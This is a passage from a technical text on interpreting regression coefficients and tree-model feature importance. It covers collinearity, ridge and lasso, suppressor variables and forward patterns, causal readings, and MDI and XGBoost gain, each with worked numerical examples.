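The alternating signs may be meaningful. In a compound with equal parts of two elements of atomic mass 16 and 64, the mean is 40 and the geometric mean is 32. With two elements of mass 40, both are 40. A positive coefficient on one and a negative coefficient on the other therefore act together as a term for how unequal the masses are, which may well help the prediction. The dataset also has other measures of spread, so even this reading is uncertain. Reading the coefficients one at a time would wrongly suggest that heavy atoms both raise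 and lower the critical temperature. Similarly, the −0.70 for floor area applies to flats of the same volume, where a larger floor area means a lower ceiling.

The size of a coefficient is also an unreliable guide. The weighted mean of the atomic radius has one of the largest coefficients in the superconductor model, but its VIF is around 10,000, which means the other features explain about 99.99% of its variance.

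### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a number α times the sum of the squared coefficients. In the formula for w, this replaces 1/λ with 1/(λ + α). Modes with eigenvalues far above α barely change, and modes with eigenvalues far below it almost disappear. For the example with correlations of 0.60 and 0.58:

| α | Coefficient of volume | Coefficient of area | Average squared error |
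|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.630 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.635 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.647 |

On both physics datasets, an α of 0.1 greatly reduced the variation between resamples and removed most of the alternation, while the predictions remained good. Sharma and colleagues also prove that a version of the VIF for ridge regression never exceeds 1/(4α), so an α of 0.025 is enough to keep it at 10 or below when the features are measured in standard deviations.

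But a stable coefficient may not be the one an analyst wants. In the table, area's coefficient is −0.70, −0.21 or 0.19, with only small differences in error. The penalty pulls the two coefficients towards each other whether or not the true effects are alike. With a very large α, each coefficient becomes proportional to its feature's plain correlation with the target, so it no longer describes their relationship with the other features held fixed.

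Analysts usually choose the α that predicts best on new rows, but often many values predict about equally well. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, used 276 features to describe the same kind of simulated liquid. As α varied over several orders of magnitude, the coefficients changed erratically, but the accuracy stayed nearly constant until α exceeded 0.1. In the wage example, the coefficient of age is negative with almost no penalty and positive with the penalty chosen for its predictions, though the two models predict wages about equally well.

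### Why lasso keeps one feature of a group

Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. People like it for explanations because it leaves a short list of features. When two identical features share a total coefficient of 1, ridge regression gives each a coefficient of 0.5, since 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1² + 0². The lasso penalty is the same for both splits.

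When the features are only nearly identical, the one with the slightly higher correlation with the target usually enters the model first and leaves little for the other to explain. In the volume and area example, if lasso minimises half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, volume enters with a coefficient of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The covariance of area with the remaining errors is then 0.58 − 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.085. This is below the penalty of 0.1, so area gets a coefficient of zero. If area had the slightly higher correlation in another sample, area would enter and volume would get a coefficient of zero.

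Many researchers had noticed this behaviour before *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proved a version of it. In the paper's setting, two features are equally good measurements of a hidden quantity that influences the target. As the sample grows and the measurement noise shrinks at a suitable rate, lasso tends to select one or the other with equal probability.

When features are correlated, a zero coefficient from lasso is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Lasso may even keep an irrelevant feature and drop a relevant one, since *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that it may fail to distinguish them when they are highly correlated. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) separates features that can replace one another from features that are correlated only in the dataset at hand, for instance because of biased sampling. Dropping one of the latter loses information that the model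 will need on other data.

One common remedy is stability selection, which runs lasso on many random halves of the data and counts how often it selects each feature. When features are correlated, lasso selects different ones in different halves, which lowers the count for each. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 rows with ten close measurements of an important hidden quantity, ten weaker features and 80 irrelevant ones. Any of the ten measurements would have been the best single feature for prediction, but lasso selected them less often than many of the weaker features. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) points out that the problem arises even with three features.

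### Correct intervals at a VIF of 50

*The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (Van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis, January 2026) seems to contradict all this. The study used simulated tables with six features and a target that depended on them linearly, with known coefficients. There were 1,000 tables for each combination of row count, from 100 to 100,000, and VIF, from 1 to 50. The 95% intervals contained the true coefficient about 95% of the time at every level of collinearity, and the estimates had no systematic bias.

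Collinearity did make the estimates less precise. The true coefficient was 2, and at a VIF of 50 the average error was 0.99 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 100,000. The variance formula predicts almost the same errors, 1.02 and 0.03, so these results mainly confirm established theory. They are also evidence against fixed VIF cut-offs, because the same VIF of 50 does little harm with 100,000 rows but produces an average error of about half the coefficient with 100. Van der Lubbe and colleagues also set a margin around the true coefficient wide enough to contain 80% of the intervals from 1,000 rows without collinearity. At a VIF of 3, none of the intervals from 1,000 rows fitted inside it.

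For small samples, the study's results match the physics results. With 100 rows and a VIF of 50, a typical interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, which is wide enough to contain the true value as often as it should. A ranking of coefficients shows only the estimate, which could easily be 3.3 in one sample and 0.7 in another. The feature could therefore rank second of the six in the first sample and last in the other.

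The two studies give different results in large samples because their data differ. The simulated target was exactly linear in the features and all the true coefficients were positive, so more rows narrowed the intervals around positive numbers. The true formula for the superconductors is unknown and may not be linear. More rows there narrow the intervals around coefficients with alternating signs. Such an interval can contain the coefficient from the best linear formula, but that coefficient still doesn't measure the separate effect of atomic mass.

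The simulation also tested the common habit of dropping features to lower the VIF. Leaving out a relevant feature that was correlated with the others biased the estimates, and stronger collinearity made the bias worse. In the example of the 200 flats, a model without volume would give area a coefficient of about 1.99, with an interval from 1.85 to 2.13. This is a good estimate of the effect of area when volume varies with it in the usual way. But the effect of area at a fixed volume is 1, which is well outside that narrow interval.

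In the pollution data from St Petersburg, the coefficient of sulphur dioxide changes sign when carbon monoxide is added to the model. It is +52 cases of illness when sulphur dioxide is the only feature and −278 when both are included. Boroughs with one more unit of sulphur dioxide have 0.316 more units of carbon monoxide on average, and carbon monoxide has a coefficient of 1,047 in the joint model. Since 0.316 × 1,047 − 278 is about 53, the coefficient of sulphur dioxide alone also reflects carbon monoxide's association with illness. Because there are only 19 boroughs, both sulphur dioxide coefficients should be reported with intervals.

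### What to report instead of a ranking

An analyst can report each coefficient with its confidence interval, but claiming that one feature matters more than another also requires an interval for the difference between their standardised coefficients. In the sample of 200 flats that gave coefficients of 1.5 for area and 0.5 for volume, the difference of 1.0 has a standard error of 1.0, so the sample doesn't show which feature has the larger effect.

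Correlated features can also share one entry. For a flat that is one standard deviation above average in both area and volume, one sample gave 1.5 + 0.5 and the other 0.4 + 1.6, so both assign €200 to size. Faletto and Bien apply the same idea to lasso by counting how often it selects at least one feature from a group, then using a weighted average of the group in the final model. But grouping hides information that matters when the features don't follow their usual relationship, as in a flat with unusually low ceilings.

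Refitting the model on resampled data shows the instability directly and also works for ridge and lasso, but the amount of variation depends on the resampling method. Refits that each leave out a fifth of the rows, as in the wage example, share most of their data, so the spread of their coefficients is only about half the standard error. The bootstrap draws as many rows as the table has, with replacement, and for an ordinary linear model the spread of the coefficients approximates the standard error.

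It can also help to calculate the effect of a change that people actually undergo. The wage model predicts a 13% higher wage for an extra year of education if age and experience stay the same, but a fixed rule links the three features in the rows that scikit-learn prints. If the rest of the survey mostly follows that rule, the data determine the combined effect of changes that fit it much more precisely than the separate coefficients. Someone who gets a year older and gains a year of experience has a predicted wage about 1% higher, since 0.0350 − 0.0309 is 0.0041 on the model's logarithmic scale. Between two people of the same age, the one with one more year of education and one less of experience has a predicted wage about 4.6% higher.

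## Suppressor variables and causal readings of coefficients

A coefficient can be precise, stable across samples and ideal for prediction, and still give a false impression of the data. The clearest cases involve suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the target by themselves but improve the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Most of the current debate goes back to examples from brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). Brain researchers train linear classifiers on many sensor readings to tell what a person was doing or seeing. Many then treat the classifier's weights as a map of the brain areas involved. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who relies on such a map and cuts in the wrong place.

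### A feature that contains only noise

In the simplest example, sensor x₁ records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Sensor x₂ records only the disturbance. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads the size of a weight as the strength of a relationship would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal.

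Four invented rows are enough to check this:

| Signal (the target) | Disturbance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |

x₂ is equally often 2 and −2 whatever the target is, so a model with only x₂ can't do better than always predicting the target's average of zero, which has a loss of 1. The best model with only x₁ multiplies it by 0.2 and has a loss of 0.8. With both features the loss is zero, so x₂ removes all the remaining error even though it is useless by itself. This problem differs from the unstable coefficients that collinearity causes, because the weights here are exact and collecting more rows would not change them.

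The −1 is also correct as a coefficient, because when two rows have the same x₁, the one with the higher x₂ has more disturbance and therefore less signal.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a medical version, in which a blood marker reveals a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. Suppose the marker is normally 10 in women and 14 in men, the disease adds 3, and both sexes get the disease equally often. A healthy man then has a reading of 14 and a sick woman one of 13, so the marker alone can mislead. This formula gives exactly 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy ones:

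(marker − 10 − 4 × man) / 3

The coefficient of "man" is −1.33. It compares men and women with the same reading, and among them, the men are less likely to be ill because a reading of 14 is normal for a man. A doctor might wrongly conclude from the coefficient that men are less prone to the disease in general.

### Twice the weight on the wrong feature

In the other example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in x₁, and both have a mean of 0 in x₂. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best possible classifier for these data is linear and gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

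The factor of two comes from the noise. Within a class, the slope of x₁ on x₂ is −0.30 / 0.15 = −2, so the best estimate of the noise in x₁ is −2x₂. Subtracting it gives x₁ + 2x₂ and reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42. In the simulated data, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ (chance variation around zero), and 0.92 for x₁ + 2x₂.

"Twice the weight" overstates the problem because the factor depends on the units. Over both classes, the standard deviation is 1.81 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂, so the standardised coefficients are in the ratio 1.81 to 0.77. With only two features, a suppressor's standardised coefficient always equals the other one times their correlation, apart from the sign, so it can't be the larger, but with three features it can. Suppose two sensors record the signal and the disturbance from the four-row table, each with a little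 noise of its own, and a third records only the disturbance. The best weights are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the standardised ones are about 1.1, 1.1 and −2, so the sensor that records no signal ranks first.

### The forward pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose leaving the classifier as it is and computing a second set of numbers for the explanation. A linear model calculates an output ŷ from the features. A forward model runs in the opposite direction and describes each feature in terms of that output:

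xⱼ = aⱼŷ + remainder

Here all quantities are measured from their means, and the remainder has to be uncorrelated with ŷ. Multiplying both sides by ŷ and averaging over the rows removes the remainder and leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) = aⱼ × Var(ŷ). Because ŷ is the weighted sum of the features, its covariance with xⱼ is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the covariance of its feature with xⱼ. For all features at once, this gives

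a = Σₓw / Var(ŷ)

where Σₓ is the table of covariances between the features and w is the list of weights. The list a is the forward pattern (Haufe and colleagues call it the activation pattern).

For the classifier with weights 1 and 2, the covariances must be computed over both classes together. The distance between the class means adds 1.5² to the variance of x₁, raising it to 3.27. The other two values stay the same.

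x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the output is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the forward pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ differs between the classes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves that in this kind of example the suppressor's entry in the best classifier's pattern is exactly zero, however strongly the noise in the two features is correlated.

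Haufe and colleagues also tested the pattern on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal reached the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance reached the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant. On average, the weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, and the forward patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

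But the paper itself points out that, for a linear model trained on squared loss without a penalty, the forward pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target. Anyone can compute those covariances one feature at a time without training a model, and in the simulation they recovered the map as well as the pattern did. The pattern adds something beyond them when the model has a penalty or another loss, or when no target is available.

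The pattern also depends on how well the model removes the noise. Ridge regression with a penalty of α = 1 on the four-row table shrinks the weights to 0.36 and −0.29, so they no longer cancel the disturbance completely. The pattern's entry for x₂ is then 44% of the entry for x₁, although x₂ still contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

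### The dispute over linear models

Wilming, Budding and colleagues conclude that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. In their view, a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test that an explanation method passes only if every feature it gives a significant non-zero score is associated with the target. Coefficients, SHAP values and many other popular methods fail this test. Haufe and colleagues argue that people rely on this association whenever they use importance scores to check a model against expert knowledge, look for scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world.

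The opposing view is that the coefficient describes the model correctly, while the pattern describes the data. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, accept that weights can mislead about the brain, but they regard the way a linear model computes its result as completely transparent. They add that the forward pattern can be "highly misleading" about the model, because it depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two models that use different features but make the same predictions have the same pattern.

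To demonstrate this, Mauri and colleagues trained two linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. They forced all weights to zero outside a box around the fluid-filled ventricles in one model and outside a single hemisphere in the other. Both models' average errors were within 6% of an unrestricted model's. Their forward patterns looked very similar and covered the whole brain, including areas where the models' weights were zero.

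The same thing happens with floor area and volume. In the lasso example, volume had a coefficient of 0.50, area had a coefficient of zero, and their correlation was 0.99. The forward pattern gives area 99% of volume's value. That is a fair description of the data, but correcting a wrong floor area in the agent's records would not change the predicted rent.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues reply with an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂ is unrelated to the target y. The best model adds the two features, so its output equals y and is independent of x₂. They question whether such a model "uses" x₂. The answer depends on what it means to change x₂. If x₂ rises in the world, x₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same, but if someone edits only x₂ in the table, the output changes. They also warn, for the same reason, that a high score for a protected attribute such as gender may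 only mean that the model is removing irrelevant variation from another feature. This is true of the blood marker, but the formula still treats a man and a woman with the same reading differently, and an auditor would want to know that.

The examples show that a reader cannot tell from a list of coefficients, even perfectly estimated ones, which features are related to the target. This is a problem with how coefficients are habitually read more than with linear models, because a coefficient is still a comparison with the other features held fixed. The pattern often does show which features are related to the target, but it cannot show how the formula uses each one. In the terms Chen and colleagues use for SHAP values, the coefficients are "true to the model" and the pattern is "true to the data".

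### How often suppressors get high weights

Suppressors would matter less in practice if they rarely got high weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested whether they do, using recordings from electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient resting with closed eyes. They divided the recording into trials, labelled these A or B at random, and added an artificial signal to the A trials at some of the 38 usable electrodes. The data therefore had natural brain noise and a signal whose location was known. They varied the signal strength and the number of electrodes that carried the signal, then trained two kinds of linear classifier.

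Electrodes without signal sometimes ranked above electrodes with it, but only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and even then they seldom made the top ten. The four-row table behaves similarly once the features are standardised. If its signal were ten times as strong, the suppressor's standardised coefficient would fall from nine tenths of the other coefficient to about a fifth.

The study is reassuring about brain recordings with a clear signal, but it covers one patient, and the signals did not follow any spatial arrangement. Haufe and colleagues' simulation mixed 10% signal with 60% of a single disturbance, the situation where suppressors do the most damage. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that it isn't easy to tell which situation a real dataset is in. They also found that testing each electrode separately produced false positives when the signal was strong, so this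 method is not a perfect standard either.

### An extension to non-linear models

The formula for the forward pattern requires a single list of weights, which a non-linear model doesn't have. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses this with PatternLocal. It starts with a method such as LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to the complicated model's outputs for similar inputs. PatternLocal then computes the small model's forward pattern from real data, giving more influence to rows close to the input being explained.

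Their test example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The target is positive if the two signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. The best classifier looks at the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

Near a point where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, the slopes of this product are 3 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −2 for x₃, so an ordinary local explanation gives the suppressor x₃ considerable importance. But the covariance of x₃ with the local linear output is zero, because it equals (3 − 1 − 2) times the variance of d. This cancellation is exact with covariances from the whole dataset, but only approximate when the method uses covariances from a small neighbourhood. In a simulation with 2,500 points, the suppressor's average score was almost zero.

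Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on a benchmark of artificial images with known important pixels. The method needs access to the training data and enough rows near the case being explained, which an outside auditor may not have.

The example also shows a weakness in the test that Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the target, because the sign of one signal doesn't help predict the target without the other. A method that gives them importance therefore fails the test, although together with x₃ they determine the target completely. Requiring an association works for linear relationships but rules out features that matter only through an interaction.

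### Direct and total effects

Suppressors are also a reason not to interpret coefficients causally. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without changing the target, much as treating a symptom may leave the disease untouched. Coefficients can misrepresent causal effects even when every feature influences the target.

Suppose X is the money a landlord spends on insulation, in thousands of euros, M is the flat's energy rating in points, and Y is the monthly rent in euros. In this invented market,

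M = 2X + noise

Y = 3M + X + noise

Spending €1,000 on insulation raises the rating by two points, and each point raises the monthly rent by €3. Insulation also keeps out street noise, which adds another €1. In total, €1,000 of insulation therefore raises the rent by 2 × 3 + 1 = €7 a month.

A linear model with X as its only feature gives X a coefficient of 7. Adding M reduces that coefficient to 1 and gives M a coefficient of 3. The 1 is the direct effect, the difference insulation makes to rent among flats with the same energy rating. A landlord who read this coefficient as the full return on insulation would underestimate the return by a factor of seven, and a larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.

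Part of insulation's effect on rent passes through the energy rating, so the rating is a mediator. When we estimate how much a rating point adds to rent, insulation is a confounder, which is a variable that influences both the feature of interest and the target. It raises the rating and also raises the rent by keeping out noise. When X and the noise term in M both have a variance of 1, a model with only M gives it a coefficient of 3.4. Adding X corrects this to 3.

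In the model with both features, the rating's coefficient is thus the full effect of a rating point, while insulation's coefficient is only a small part of its effect. The list of coefficients doesn't show this difference. Reading all the coefficients in the same way is a mistake that the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which medical papers often list every coefficient of a model. Researchers usually choose the other features in such a model to estimate one effect properly, and that choice may be wrong for estimating the effects of those other features.

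The coefficient of a confounder can itself be confounded. Suppose demand for housing in a district leads landlords to spend more on insulation and also raises rents directly. Let X equal demand plus independent noise with the same variance, and let each unit of demand add €2 to the rent. If demand is missing from the table, the coefficient of M is still 3, but the coefficient of X becomes 2, which is neither the direct effect of X nor its total effect.

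Switching to a forward model does not protect against confounding, as Mauri and colleagues show with real data. They compared the brain scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease, aged 77 on average, and 336 healthy people, aged 44 on average. Age is a confounder because it changes the brain and also makes the disease more likely. Their forward model estimates how the disease changes each part of the scan. When it included age, the map of the disease highlighted shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Without age, the map mostly showed ordinary ageing. Diagnostic accuracy was 88.1% with age and 87.4% without it, so one could hardly tell from the predictions that the map's meaning had changed.

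An analyst often cannot tell from the data alone which features are confounders and which are mediators. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a market in which the energy rating determines spending on insulation can produce the same table as above. The coefficient of X is again 1, but it now equals the total effect, since the rating no longer depends on insulation. The analyst needs a source other than the table to know whether the rating or the spending comes first.

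People sometimes need the direct effect. In the pneumonia records, intensive care mediated the effect of asthma on survival, and the hospitals needed the effect of asthma with the level of care held fixed. The wage model includes occupation as a feature, and education may lead to a better-paid occupation. If so, the 13% for an extra year of education leaves out any raise that comes from moving into a better-paid occupation.

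## How tree models add up loss reduction into feature importance

In a small tree such as the one for the six flats, a path of two answers explains a prediction. In a forest of 500 trees with typical paths of ten questions, the same kind of explanation would list about 5,000 answers, and floor area would appear repeatedly with slightly different thresholds. Each tree is readable by itself, as Scornet notes, but the prediction is an average over all of them. With boosting, a single path explains even less, because each later tree only corrects what the earlier trees got wrong.

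Tree models usually use an importance score in place of coefficients. A feature's score is the total reduction in loss from the splits on that feature. This score is called mean decrease in impurity (MDI) in random forests and gain in boosted trees.

### Impurity and the choice of a split

A node is a group of training rows that arrive at the same question or leaf, and its impurity is a measure of how mixed their target values are. For a numerical target such as rent, the impurity is the variance. For a yes/no target, there are two common measures. If p is the share of "yes" rows in the node, they are

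Gini index = 2p(1 − p)

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The Gini index of a node is the probability that two rows drawn at random from it, with replacement, have different outcomes. For any number of classes, this equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares.

| Share of "yes" rows | Variance (yes = 1, no = 0) | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
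| 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures are zero when every row has the same outcome and highest when the outcomes are evenly mixed. The Gini index is twice the variance. Each measure also corresponds to a training loss, so a split that reduces impurity also reduces that loss. The variance is the squared loss of a node that predicts its own average, and the entropy is, up to a constant factor, the logarithmic loss of a node that predicts its own share of "yes" rows.

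To choose a split, CART calculates how far each candidate would reduce the impurity:

decrease = impurity of the node − (share of rows going left × impurity on the left) − (share of rows going right × impurity on the right)

The tree-building algorithm tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, which is why the flats tree has thresholds of 50 and 70 m² for flats of 40, 60 and 80 m². It chooses the split that reduces the loss most.

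### The MDI formula

The MDI of a feature adds up these decreases over every node that splits on the feature, and weights each one by the share of all training rows that reach the node:

MDI of a feature = sum over its nodes of (rows in the node / all rows) × decrease

Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans, and half of the borrowers defaulted. The Gini index at the root, the node with all the rows, is 0.5. The tree first splits on payment history. Of the 60 borrowers who had missed a payment before, 45 defaulted, and of the other 40, only 5 did. The Gini index is 0.375 in the first group and 0.219 in the second, so

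decrease from payment history = 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.375 − 0.4 × 0.219 = 0.1875

The tree then splits the group of 60 on income. All 30 borrowers with a low income defaulted, as did 15 of the 30 with a higher income. The two new groups have Gini indices of 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so the decrease within this node is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. Since 60% of the loans reach the node, this split adds 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 to income's importance.

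The two scores add up to 0.2625. Dividing each by this total, a step called normalisation, gives 71% for payment history and 29% for income. These percentages don't show how well the tree predicts, because they add up to 100 whether the tree is excellent or nearly useless.

The raw scores do contain that information. The three leaves hold 40%, 30% and 30% of the loans, so the remaining impurity is 0.4 × 0.219 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2375. Adding the 0.2625 from the two splits gives 0.5, the impurity at the root. The amounts add up exactly because each split starts from the impurity left by the split above it. Scornet proves the same identity for the variance of a numerical target and points out that dividing the sum of the scores by the variance at the root gives the tree's R², the share of the variance it explains.

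In the tree for the six flats, the first split on floor area reduced the loss from 42,200 to 10,950, a fall of 31,250. The second split on floor area reduced it by another 7,350, and the split on age by 1,200. Floor area therefore has an MDI of 38,600 and age has an MDI of 1,200, or 97% and 3% of the total. These scores depend on where the tree stops growing. If we allow the tree a third question, it also splits the four smaller flats by age, which raises age's score by 2,400 to 3,600, three times its earlier value. Floor area's score stays at 38,600.

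The scores also depend on the choice of impurity measure. With entropy instead of the Gini index, the same two splits of the same loans reduce the impurity by 0.296 and 0.187, so payment history gets 61% and income 39%. Entropy gives more weight to producing a group in which everyone has the same outcome, as the income split does.

The plain error rate makes a poor impurity, although it would seem a more natural choice than either. If each leaf of the loan tree predicts its more common outcome, the first split reduces the number of wrong predictions from 50 to 20. The income split leaves it at 20, because the 15 higher-income borrowers who repaid are misclassified before the split, and half of all the higher-income borrowers, also 15 people, are misclassified after it. Income would have a score of zero, although the split isolates 30 borrowers who all defaulted.

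Software can use the weighted decrease to limit splits as well as to compute importance scores. In NeuroData's tree library, for instance, an analyst can set a minimum decrease, and the algorithm doesn't make splits below that minimum.

### From CART to forests and boosting

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) traces this kind of score to the 1984 book in which Breiman and colleagues introduced CART. The original measure also included surrogate splits. A surrogate split uses another feature to send almost the same rows left and right as the chosen split does. It is mainly used to handle missing values. If the bank has no payment history for a borrower, the surrogate can determine which branch the borrower follows.

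Suppose the bank also records card debt, and a split on it agrees with the split on payment history for 94 of the 100 loans. The card debt split would give a group of 60 with 42 defaults and a group of 40 with 8, reducing impurity by 0.12. The tree never uses card debt, so card debt has an MDI of zero. The 1984 measure adds up, at every node, the decrease that each feature's surrogate split would have achieved, so card debt gets 0.12 from the root alone. A feature is therefore less likely to disappear from the ranking just because the tree split on a slightly better one. But the scores no longer add up to the total fall in impurity, since payment history and card debt both get credit for much of the same fall.

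Breiman's random forests don't use surrogates. A feature's MDI in a forest is the average of its MDIs in the individual trees, counting only the splits each tree actually makes. Like surrogates, the random choice of candidate features gives some credit to features that a stronger one would otherwise hide. In Breiman's algorithm, each split of a regression tree considers a third of the features by default, so payment history is often not among the candidates, and card debt can then be chosen. Breiman also introduced permutation importance with random forests, which measures how much the error rises when the values of one feature are shuffled. Unlike MDI, which requires a tree structure, it works for any model.

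Jerome Friedman adapted the 1984 measure to boosting in *Greedy Function Approximation*, his 2001 paper on gradient boosting machines. He called the result relative influence. For each tree, it adds up the improvement in squared error from every split on a feature, again without surrogates. The improvement from one split is

(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rows on the two sides and ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are their average targets. For the first split of the flats this is (4 × 2 / 6) × (705 − 1,080)² = 187,500, which is six times the fall of 31,250, because Friedman's formula adds up the squared errors of the six flats and the loss averages them.

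Friedman then averaged over the trees and took the square root, reasoning that the sum is in squared units. He scaled the results so that the largest was 100. The square root brings the scores closer together. In the flats tree, where floor area scores 100, age scores 3 without the square root and 18 with it. Anyone comparing an older plot of relative influence with a current library's output should check whether both use the square root.

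### The split gain in XGBoost

XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting library, calculates the value of a split from the first and second derivatives of the loss, so the same formula works for many losses. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives this formula as follows.

Boosting has already produced a prediction for every row, and a new tree will add some amount w to the predictions of all the rows in one leaf. For a single row, let g be the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction and h the second derivative. Adding w then changes the loss of that row by approximately

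gw + ½hw²

Let G be the sum of the g's over the rows in the leaf and H the sum of the h's. XGBoost adds two penalties to the loss. One is ½λw² for each leaf, which discourages large corrections, and the other is a fixed charge γ for each leaf, which discourages large trees. The leaf therefore contributes

Gw + ½(H + λ)w² + γ

to the total. This is smallest at w = −G / (H + λ), where it equals −½G² / (H + λ) + γ. A split replaces one leaf with two, so the total falls by

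gain = ½ × [G₁² / (H₁ + λ) + G₂² / (H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)² / (H₁ + H₂ + λ)] − γ

where 1 and 2 stand for the left and right leaf.

For the six flats, boosting starts by predicting €830 for each. With squared loss, g is −2 times the error (the actual rent minus the prediction) and h is 2. At a threshold of 70 m², the four smaller flats have errors that add up to −500, and the two large flats have errors that add up to 500:

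| Leaf | G | H | w when λ = 0 | w when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 m² | 1,000 | 8 | −125 | −111 |
| Above 70 m² | −1,000 | 4 | 250 | 200 |

Without penalties, the gain is ½ × (1,000,000 / 8 + 1,000,000 / 4 − 0) = 187,500, the same as Friedman's improvement. With λ = 1, it is ½ × (1,000,000 / 9 + 1,000,000 / 5) = 155,556. The penalty shrinks the correction for the large flats more because that leaf has only two rows.

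The penalty γ is a threshold that a split's loss reduction must exceed. A first split on age has a gain of 21,600 without penalties and 18,514 with λ = 1. If γ is also set to 20,000, the gain is negative and the split isn't worth making, while the split on floor area still has a gain of 135,556. Raising γ can therefore remove a weak feature from both the model and the importance ranking.

With squared loss, the approximation is exact. For a yes/no target, boosting usually adds up log-odds, as logistic regression does. In that case, g is the predicted probability p minus the outcome (1 or 0), and h is p(1 − p). If the bank's model starts at a probability of 0.5 for each loan, the split on payment history has G = −15 and H = 15 in the group of 60, and G = 15 and H = 10 in the group of 40. Its gain without penalties is ½ × (225 / 15 + 225 / 10) = 18.75. This is 100 times the Gini decrease of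 0.1875, but only because half of the borrowers defaulted and the model started at 0.5. Applying the corrections in full would reduce the total logarithmic loss over the 100 loans by about 20.0, so the gain is a fair estimate of the reduction here.

In boosting, unlike in a single tree, the gains also don't add up to the total fall in loss. Each gain is calculated as if the model applied the correction in full, but in practice the algorithm applies only a fraction of it. If it applies half of the correction from the first split of the flats, the squared error falls by three quarters of the recorded 187,500. If it applies a tenth, the error falls by only 19% of the recorded gain, and the next trees record gains for removing much of the same error. The gains from all the trees then add up to about five times the actual fall in loss. They can still show each feature's share, but their total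 has no direct meaning.

Early trees dominate the total because gains tend to shrink from round to round. With half corrections and one split per tree, the second tree for the flats splits on floor area at 50 m² and has a gain of about 84,000, less than half that of the first tree. *CRAFT-GBM* (Kuok, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to speed up boosting by using past gains to decide which features the algorithm still needs to search in each round. This is difficult because gains from different rounds aren't directly comparable, and a feature has no observed gain in rounds that skip it. The method converts each gain g to g / (g + s), where s is the median positive gain from an earlier round, to put the gains on a comparable scale. It also records the best first split that each searched feature could have offered, even if another feature's split was chosen. An ordinary importance score counts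 only the chosen splits.

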